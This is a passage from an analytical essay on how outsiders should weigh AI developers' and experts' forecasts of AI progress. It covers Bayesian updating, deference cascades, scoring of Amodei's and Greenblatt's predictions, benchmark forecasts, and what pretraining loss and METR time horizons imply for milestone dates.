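The strength of that inference depends on what the insiders would have said if their data had been disappointing. A company that wants investors and recruits might talk about fast progress anyway. Again using invented numbers, suppose the outsider in the example thinks a company would talk this way 90% of the time if the insiders' theory is right and 60% of the time if the slower one is. Hearing such talk raises her probability for the insiders' theory from 40% to 50%, and her forecast for the milestone from 30% to 35%.

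An evaluator then examines the company's data and reports an acceleration. If the forecaster thinks the evaluator would report one 80% of the time under the insiders' theory and 10% of the time under the slower theory, her forecast rises to 54%. The report changes her forecast substantially even though she had already taken the company's views into account. Mowshowitz's criticism applies to people who ignored the insiders entirely or already considered them as reliable as METR.

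### Adopting the insiders' dates or only their evidence

If the outsider in the example adopted the insiders' forecast, she would go from 30% to 60% on hearing it. The next expected gain would then be no news to her either. This makes sense if the insiders know everything relevant that she knows, and more, and if she trusts them to draw the right conclusions. Elga describes someone deferring to their future self in the same complete way.

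She may trust their data more than their judgement. Company staff see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations at stake, and may know less than she does about, say, how long businesses take to adopt new tools. In that case she should draw her own conclusions from the data. Greenblatt took this approach in April 2026, after Anthropic's staff had reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. He didn't take their word for the figure, but he wrote in the title of his post that if the model had actually made them that productive, he would radically shorten his timelines.

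Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes another kind of partial trust. As a journalist in 2015, he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. He was dismayed that so many of them worried about AI, and wrote a critical article. He now works for a funder he had once profiled, and says he was plainly wrong to dismiss them. The people he met disagreed about AI's dangers, and still do, but they shared an openness to the idea that AI would improve quickly and might change the world. Being right about that doesn't show which of their more specific views is right, so he trusts the group much more than he did without adopting its most dramatic forecasts. For example, he is extremely sceptical of a prediction that the economy will grow by 30% a year, but he once would have dismissed it outright.

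Taking only the evidence is hard. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* notes that a listener who hears a date along with technical reasons for it may believe the reasons persuaded them when they just trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the best counterarguments, in which case the listener is still relying on the speaker's choice of evidence.

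The bigger danger, and the subject of the post, is that a community may treat everyone's timelines as independent when they all come from the same ten or so people. This can happen because people rarely say how they arrived at their dates. Hearing the same view repeated then makes the community's members too confident.

Suppose an outsider gives early dates a 20% chance, and then four acquaintances tell her that they expect AGI by 2030. If each had worked this out alone, she might reasonably double her odds on early dates four times, from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. If all four took their date from the same forecaster, she has heard one opinion and should double her odds only once, which gives 33%. (The numbers are again invented.)

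*Deference on AI timelines survey results* reports whom 91 users of two online forums said they deferred to most in October 2022. One reader noted that the respondents gave more weight to Cotra than Epoch AI did in a similar exercise, and less to the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety. Cotra's report had centred on the 2050s, so people who copy each other's views can spread late dates as easily as early ones.

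Four years later, many of the most prominent warnings about imminent danger still came from people who knew each other well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls them "a small world" and notes that Cotra, who works at METR, and Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, are married. An outsider who hears both of them, along with others who have read the same METR report, shouldn't count each as a separate confirmation, though colleagues and couples can examine different evidence and reach their own conclusions.

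Forecasters can make their views easier to learn from by saying which parts are their own. One participant in the discussion of *Broad Timelines* usually publishes probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, so that readers don't count other people's opinions twice. Taking those opinions into account would make this forecaster's median somewhat later but also raise their probability that advanced AI arrives very soon.

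## Whether developers' expectations can be trusted

An outsider might move her forecasts of AI progress earlier because a company's staff say they correctly predicted their new model's capabilities. She is then trusting that they made the prediction beforehand and are reporting it honestly. Sceptics doubt both, because they think a company would talk about fast progress whatever it privately expected, and because outsiders often first hear of a prediction after it has come true.

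### The sceptics' case

Developers can more easily raise money from investors, sell subscriptions and recruit researchers if people believe that much better AI is a year or two away. In April 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told a reporter that AI employees would be working inside big companies within a year, with their own memories, roles and logins. A year later, Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) called the prediction "dead wrong" and attributed it to executives' financial interest in hype.

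A developer's figures can serve as advertising even when they are true. When Anthropic told prospective investors that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions, it was also promoting Claude Code, the programming tool it sells. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of the code is used without human edits. It also warns that no outside party has verified several of the company's operating figures.

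A company can also choose which of its predictions to publish. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described some forecasts that had worked very well, but readers had no way to know whether the company had made others and left them out.

Hindsight is a problem even for honest people. In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive looked back to 2019 and said "We had these predictions" that within five years models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. He may well have had them, but the audience couldn't tell how specific they had been, how confident he was at the time, or what else he had expected that never happened.

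Some sceptics compare what companies tell the public with what they tell investors. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that Anthropic was projecting revenue of $34.5 billion for 2027, which seemed far too little for a company that expected AGI that year. But the projection turned out to be too low. By September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was already running at around $65 billion a year.

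### What a statement is worth if a company would make it anyway

Likelihood ratios show how much of the sceptics' case an outsider should accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outsider thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely. A new model has a 90% chance of making a certain gain if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. When a model makes a gain, the company that built it says "we expected this" 95% of the time, whether or not it really did expect the gain.

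| Evidence | Chance if progress is fast | Chance if progress is slow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes the gain | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| The company then says it expected the gain | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Both | 85.5% | 28.5% | 3 |

The gain raises her probability of fast progress from 50% to 75%, and the company's statement doesn't change it further. She can ignore the company's claims about its own foresight and still learn from the score, provided that someone reliable measured it. Sceptics who dismiss the gain itself as hype because a self-interested company announced it are ignoring evidence that doesn't depend on the company's motives.

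Selective publication can make a successful prediction almost useless as evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a good forecaster is right 80% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time (invented numbers again). Each makes ten independent predictions in private, then announces one that came true. The poor forecaster has a 97% chance of at least one success, so the announcement is almost equally likely from either, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.03. If each had published a single prediction in advance, a success would have a ratio of 2.7. If one of them had published all ten in advance and got eight right, the ratio in favour of the good forecaster would be about 200.

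By the same arithmetic, a statement that hurts the speaker can be strong evidence. If a company would admit to a slowdown 20% of the time when progress was slow and 2% of the time when it was fast, an admission would multiply the odds of slow progress by ten.

A motive to exaggerate makes a statement uninformative only if the speaker would have made it regardless of the facts, and even then the statement may be true. Finding out whether developers' predictions have been too optimistic requires comparing their past predictions with what happened.

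### Who was too slow, and by how much

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over roughly the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were almost the only group to overestimate it, and they did so only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

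Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of predictions from specialists and superforecasters. The table gives some of his and other people's forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a changing set of difficult programming problems.

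| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

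Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, but the score he expected in 2030 still came more than three years early. His time horizon forecast of six hours was better and looked about right in October. His forecast that the leading developers' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But even the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers thought extreme, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, well below Anthropic's actual rate.

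He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the old one, and the fast one continued. He had also misread how benchmark scores rise. While a score is low, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, because each is a doubling. Someone who saw the score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another gain of two points will predict that a score of 10% will rise only to 12%.

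The panel's own publications also suggest that experts have underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted the best LiveCodeBench Pro score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. (Todd's figure of 53% presumably comes from a different set.) The institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

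Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were less pessimistic, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow.

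Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

This record counts against the argument from incentives. Most of the surveyed researchers had less to gain from hype than the head of an AI company, yet they were off by nearly three decades on this question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* noted that the great majority of its members' forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. On the questions settled since then, progress has mostly exceeded the panel's forecasts, in the direction of the leaders' warnings. But those warnings were about superintelligence, and that question has not yet been settled.

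### How leaders' predictions get into the record

The comparison between leaders and panels is uneven. Everyone on a panel answers the same dated questions, so the organisers count the misses along with the hits. Company leaders choose what to predict and how vaguely, in interviews, essays and policy papers, so whoever scores them later has to decide which remarks were predictions and what they meant. Unlike the panel's median, a rule such as "six months means six to 18" can therefore change depending on which remarks the scorer includes.

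How accurate developers' predictions look also depends on who counts as a leader. *2025 in AI predictions* lists an offer by Victor Taelin, founder of the small company HOC, to bet up to $100,000 that HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could, and HOC did not have one by then. People who ask whether AI leaders were right usually mean the heads of three or four very successful companies, which succeeded partly because AI progressed quickly. If progress had stalled, the leaders of the surviving companies might be people who had predicted a stall.

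Luck is harder to rule out because the correct forecasts were not independent. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro scores, time horizon and revenue all rose quickly for related reasons, so anyone who always predicts fast progress would have beaten the panel on all four without understanding why. Todd also fitted his rule to results he already knew. The rule will deserve more trust if it works for the next 18 months.

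### What well-informed outsiders predicted for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed forecasts from a different group, 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey about what would happen by the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and they were not a typical group. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

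The survey covered five benchmarks, four categories of danger that OpenAI rates in its models, three companies' revenue, and public concern about technology.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
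| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark results well, with one large error, but they underestimated revenue by almost a factor of two, partly because the starting figure was out of date. It was $4.7 billion, from August 2024, and by December the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it actually grew 4.8-fold. Tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

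Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the benchmark questions but only 58% of the time on revenue, so these respondents were fairly well calibrated about benchmarks but overconfident about revenue.

Respondents who gave early dates for human-level AI had forecast higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but a difference that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The year's results therefore don't show that the respondents with early dates were exaggerating, but they don't support those dates either.

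Epoch AI advised the group not to change its views much over SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was seven points too high. The respondents had good reasons for their forecasts, since reasoning models suit coding problems and companies train hard for this benchmark. Each model failed on some problems, but the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve 87% of the benchmark's problems. The reviewer found it slightly puzzling that scores stopped near 80% and thought chance might explain it. Because the miss was small and the respondents' reasoning still holds, the result is a poor reason to rethink AI progress in general.

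Suspicion of developers made some forecasts worse. Many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since a model that hacks well attracts scrutiny, and this seems to be one reason the group's forecast was 20 points too low. Another is that the survey gave 35% as the best score so far, although, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, a US government institute had already measured 45%. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high, which OpenAI did.

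Other details support the sceptics. Nobody could score the question about AI's power to persuade people, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. In OpenAI's own tests, its model o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. Anyone who measured the next year's progress from OpenAI's figure would have underestimated it.

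### "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made his best-known prediction at the same Council on Foreign Relations event, on 10 March 2025. He said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that within a year it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline was therefore 10 September 2025, and the second, more hedged one was in March 2026.

He never said whose code he meant. The question had been about jobs, which suggests he meant programming in general, and on that reading he was clearly wrong. Shortly after the deadline, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction. Claude's answer began "Grade: F" and estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but a true figure near 90% would be very surprising.

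Amodei defended a narrower version. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that even the narrower version was false. Drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff, he estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged into its shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90%. The company's figure would be closer to 90% if it included scripts that someone ran once and threw away, but most listeners wouldn't count those.

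Greenblatt also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei. "Three to six months" suggests a median of about four and a half months and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six, which leaves a 35% chance of a miss. Greenblatt had expected the prediction to fail, and thought he would have earned a little over one bit of credit, meaning the outcome was somewhat more than twice as likely on his view as on Amodei's. That is a modest penalty for a miss that critics treated as a humiliation. However, Greenblatt had not published a full forecast beforehand, so his side of the comparison is also partly a reconstruction.

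He was more bothered that Amodei had declared success without clearly correcting himself. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even about simple facts. He does believe precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check them.

The share kept rising after the deadline. In January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the head of Claude Code had not written any code himself for over two months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave a figure for the whole company that June, and the prospectus gave another in October.

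| Date | Months after the prediction | AI's share of Anthropic's code |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% of merged lines (Greenblatt's estimate) |
| May 2026 | 14 | More than 80% of merged lines |
| September 2026 | 18 | More than 90% of "contributions" |

According to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's leaders were including scripts and experimental code when they spoke of 90% or more, which is the generous count Greenblatt had described. Anthropic calls its 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. So the narrow version of the prediction came true between a few months and a year late, depending on what one counts, which is roughly what Todd's rule would suggest.

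In March 2026, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's prediction, which the blog had saved a year earlier, expecting to mock it. The blog judged that AI probably was generating 90% of new lines of code everywhere, if not more, but called Amodei's remark "too facile". People were using AI to make programs that nobody would otherwise have written, so AI's share of new lines no longer showed how much of programmers' old work it had taken over.

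Anthropic's other figures have the same weakness. The company reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and admitted that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The prospectus put the average for the following quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Either output rose more than fivefold in three months, or the two figures measure different things.

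An outsider can assess Amodei's predictions separately from his claims about what has already happened. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code. Amodei predicted a huge increase that many people thought ridiculous, and his timing was too early by a matter of months. But he was a poor judge of whether the increase had already happened.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

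Anthropic's larger prediction concerns what it calls powerful AI, a system more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer, and running as millions of fast copies. Even the company's wording has varied. Greenblatt's analysis for Redwood Research traces the versions:

- Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.
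- Anthropic's formal submission to the White House science office in March 2025 said that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".
- The company's blog post about that submission said "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the essay.

The last version is the one people quote, and it is much stronger than the essay it cites. At the Council on Foreign Relations that same month, Amodei gave a looser date, saying such models would arrive in another two, three or "maybe four years", which could mean as late as 2029. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" and added that if the technology stalled, people would spend the next ten years laughing at him. Anthropic and its chief executive therefore gave several different forecasts within one month, and a supporter could later cite whichever best matched what happened.

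Greenblatt interpreted the firmest wording as a probability of about 50%. He would count the prediction as false if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do any of three things: run AI research and development without human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company in most fields, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

His 6% estimate rested mainly on trends. In November 2025, METR's long-run trend implied that by the end of 2026 models would have a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. That seemed far short of what automating a research company within months would require. He thought trend-breaking discoveries in AI happen roughly once every ten years, so he didn't want to count on one. He also expected the last few missing skills to take a long time.

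Greenblatt's extrapolation was too slow by at least half a year on the measure he trusted most. Models reached a time horizon of 3 hours at 80% reliability by April 2026, and by June METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more at 50% reliability.

That doesn't make Anthropic right. In the timeline Greenblatt wrote on the company's behalf, AI would speed up its research engineers by a factor of 1.8 in March 2026 and 5 in September, when it could do a junior research engineer's job with a little supervision. By December it would have fully automated research engineering. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, which is above the March figure, though the company thinks the real gain was lower. The September and December checkpoints look out of reach. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that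 in August Claude could carry out most of a task from a general instruction in about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

As of early December 2026, the period covered by Amodei's prediction hasn't ended. AI has done one thing in his description, proving unsolved theorems, but not others. That will make the prediction harder to score, because supporters can point to the mathematics and critics to the office jobs.

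Greenblatt described in advance a case in which a year's progress falls between his own forecast and the Anthropic timeline, which may be roughly what happens in 2026. He said he would then bring his dates forward, and that Anthropic should probably push its dates back. The models would be better than he had expected but worse than Anthropic had.

### What makes an expectation usable

Outsiders can learn the most from expectations that developers publish before the result, with a date, a number and a probability. Amodei's prediction about code had a date and a number but didn't specify which code it covered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has given March 2028 as the date for automated AI research. He called this an internal goal, and Greenblatt couldn't tell how far it was also a forecast, so missing it might show only that OpenAI was ambitious, not that it forecast badly.

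Company leaders leave out the probability more often than any other part of a forecast, and without it nobody can work out how much credibility they should lose if the forecast is wrong. The table compares Greenblatt's 6% for powerful AI by early 2027 with three readings of Anthropic's "we expect", and shows how far the result would shift the odds between Greenblatt's view and Anthropic's.

| Probability that Anthropic meant | If powerful AI arrives on time | If it doesn't |
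|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.2 times towards Anthropic | 1.3 times towards Greenblatt |
| 50% | 8.3 times towards Anthropic | 1.9 times towards Greenblatt |
| 80% | 13.3 times towards Anthropic | 4.7 times towards Greenblatt |

A miss would barely count against the company if it meant a 25% chance, but should seriously damage its credibility if it meant 80%. Until it says which it meant, it can take credit for a bold forecast if it is right and excuse a miss by saying the forecast was cautious.

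Some individuals already meet the standard. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's 60% probability that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. The prediction was wrong, and anyone can see by how much. It was still far closer to the real date than the researchers' median of 2054, so simply marking it "false" would convey little about its accuracy. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews ten predictions in five areas, including video, game design and mathematics. In each area, the forecaster named one task that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If those probabilities were sound, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. Even with predictions this specific, one of the results was more ambiguous than the forecaster had assumed.

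Companies could make short-term predictions that other people can check more easily than anyone else, because they see their own results first. Greenblatt would like them to forecast which engineering tasks AI will complete unaided over the next three to 12 months, and how much it will speed up their engineers. He worries that articles like his will lead executives to make no predictions, and he has promised to go out of his way to praise any who make such predictions.

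## Whether a predicted score says when a milestone will arrive

A developer could correctly predict the score of every model it builds and still not know when AI will replace its programmers. To forecast the date of a milestone, a forecaster has to estimate how fast scores are improving and what score is needed to reach it. Developers' predictions usually cover only the rate of improvement. An expected score can therefore still change the forecast date, because people learn what a model with that score can do once the model exists.

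Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster is sure the best model's score on some index will rise by 10 points a year, from 140 at the start of 2027. She doesn't know what score the milestone requires, and thinks 150, 160 and 170 are equally likely. The milestone will therefore arrive at the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, and her average date is the end of 2028. At the end of 2027, a new model scores 150, as she predicted, but doesn't reach the milestone. This rules out 150, so her average date moves to the middle of 2029. If the model had reached the milestone, her date would have moved a year earlier, to the end of 2027. In both cases her estimate of the pace stays the same, and the date changes because she has learned more about what score the milestone requires.

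### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pretraining loss very accurately, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's post that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, also said that nobody on Earth could tell. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and a later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open problems in mathematics.

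Forecasters can infer little from the scores alone about what a model will be able to do. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the model that scored 0.76 gave it about 47%. A forecaster who knew in 2023 that this probability would rise by seven percentage points would have had no obvious way to work out that the model would settle questions mathematicians had puzzled over for decades.

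Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. His forecast could therefore come true on schedule without showing when a particular milestone will arrive.

The pace is uncertain too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The next table shows how long a developer would take to get from 0.76 to 0.69 at each of these rates and at the average rate since GPT-4. The average assumes that the model at 0.76 came about three and a half years after GPT-4.

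| Rate of improvement | Fall per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months |
| Average since GPT-4 | 0.043 | 20 months |
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 38 months |

Which row to use depends on why the trend line changed slope. Pachocki mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a lesser extent, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but said they had developed some of the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex.

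gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR should have considered a duller explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare compute to use. gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It fits Pachocki's account fairly well. If it is right, much of the steep line is catching up, and the average since GPT-4 is a better guide to the next few years.

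The bend may also be partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured the curve. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned about this. Mowshowitz doubts it but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage contains 100 tokens and a model's loss averages 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model still has a total loss of 90, but its average rises to 1.00. Such a change could hide progress made before 2026 and so exaggerate the contrast with later progress. It couldn't explain the steep fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Developers could avoid the problem by reporting loss per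 byte of text, as Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested.

### More ability at the same loss

Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss the capability a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's reply to Pachocki, that loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But reinforcement learning can then make the model much more capable without changing its loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports the figures Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models.

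| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI score rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. That is more than a year and a half of progress at 13.6 points a year, the trend Anthropic later used. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored well below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

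A milestone therefore has no single required loss. A developer with better reinforcement learning could reach the milestone at a higher loss than a rival. This also makes it hard to tell whether the model with a loss of 0.76 solved mathematics problems because of its lower loss. Mowshowitz points out that everything about the models was improving at the same time.

Equal steps in loss need not be equal steps in ability either. The share of avoidable error a step removes depends on the floor below which loss can't fall, and nobody knows where that floor is. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 on OpenAI's code removes 44% of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 15% if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects progress to look slower near the floor, but he also expects each small gain there to bring a larger increase in intelligence.

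### How long a task the Automated Coder needs to handle

METR's time horizon looks easier to interpret, since its unit is hours of human work. A forecaster still has to decide how long a task an AI must complete before a company would rather lose its programmers than the AI. The AI Futures Project makes this an explicit input to its forecasts for the Automated Coder, and has used both one year and three years of work as the required horizon. If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation is:

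months until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)

The best models had a time horizon of about 3 hours at 80% success in April 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the time horizon doubles every four months, another of the Project's inputs, the formula gives these dates.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Arrival of the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | May 2029 |
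| Three years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | December 2029 |

Tripling the required horizon adds about 1.6 doublings, whatever the present horizon is, so it delays the milestone by a little over six months. These dates are cruder than the Project's own forecasts. Its full model allows for AI speeding up AI research and for later doublings taking less time, which brings the milestone earlier.

An on-trend model moves the date much less, and not at all if the forecaster is certain of the four-month doubling time. Suppose instead that she gives that doubling time a 60% chance and a six-month one a 40% chance (invented numbers again). With a required horizon of one year, the wait is about 38 months at the faster pace and 56 at the slower one, for a weighted average of 45.

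Six months later a new model comes out. The horizon should have grown 2.8-fold at the faster pace or twofold at the slower one, and METR estimates that it grew exactly 2.8-fold. But these measurements are noisy. Lee quotes David Rein of METR saying that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. If the new estimate is about as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, and errors follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, the result is only about 1.15 times as likely at the faster pace as at the slower one. Her probability for the faster pace therefore rises from 60% to 63%, and her average date becomes less than three weeks earlier.

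If a forecaster changes her mind about whether the Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year or three, her date moves about ten times as far as this on-trend result moves it. Even if METR's measurements were precise enough to give a likelihood ratio of 3, the result would move her date by only about four months.

People can learn about the horizon required for the milestone from how well models with a known horizon perform at real jobs. Waiting for more scores won't settle what horizon is required, because no AI has reached the milestone yet.

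### Benchmark hours and real work

Some people on social media panicked when METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 16-hour horizon. Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the figure describes software tasks that the model completes only half the time. It doesn't show that the model can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, or do any of them reliably. METR's tasks also exclude the projects lasting months or years that engineers oversee. Marcus added that much of the recent gain probably came from giving models tools, such as programs that run and check their code, and that such tools may help less in fields where checking is harder.

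Marcus's point about reliability matters for dates. Starting the calculation for a one-year requirement from 3 hours at 80% success, instead of 16 hours at 50%, moves the Automated Coder's arrival from August 2028 to May 2029. But if horizons at both success rates keep doubling at the same pace, the stricter standard adds only a fixed delay, and Marcus acknowledges that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape as its 50% graph. He would have a stronger case against early dates if the 95% or 99% horizon were growing more slowly, but he notes that nobody has those data.

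How much reliability a milestone requires also depends on how much effort it takes to check the output. A commenter on the post observed that researchers can run an agent, keep its successes and throw away the rest, so they may find a 50% success rate extremely useful. A company that sends the output straight to customers can't remove the failures first.

Code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. One entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A model that scores 80% might then produce acceptable code for only about 40% of the problems. But if maintainers rejected the same share every year, a forecaster would have no new reason to doubt the trend.

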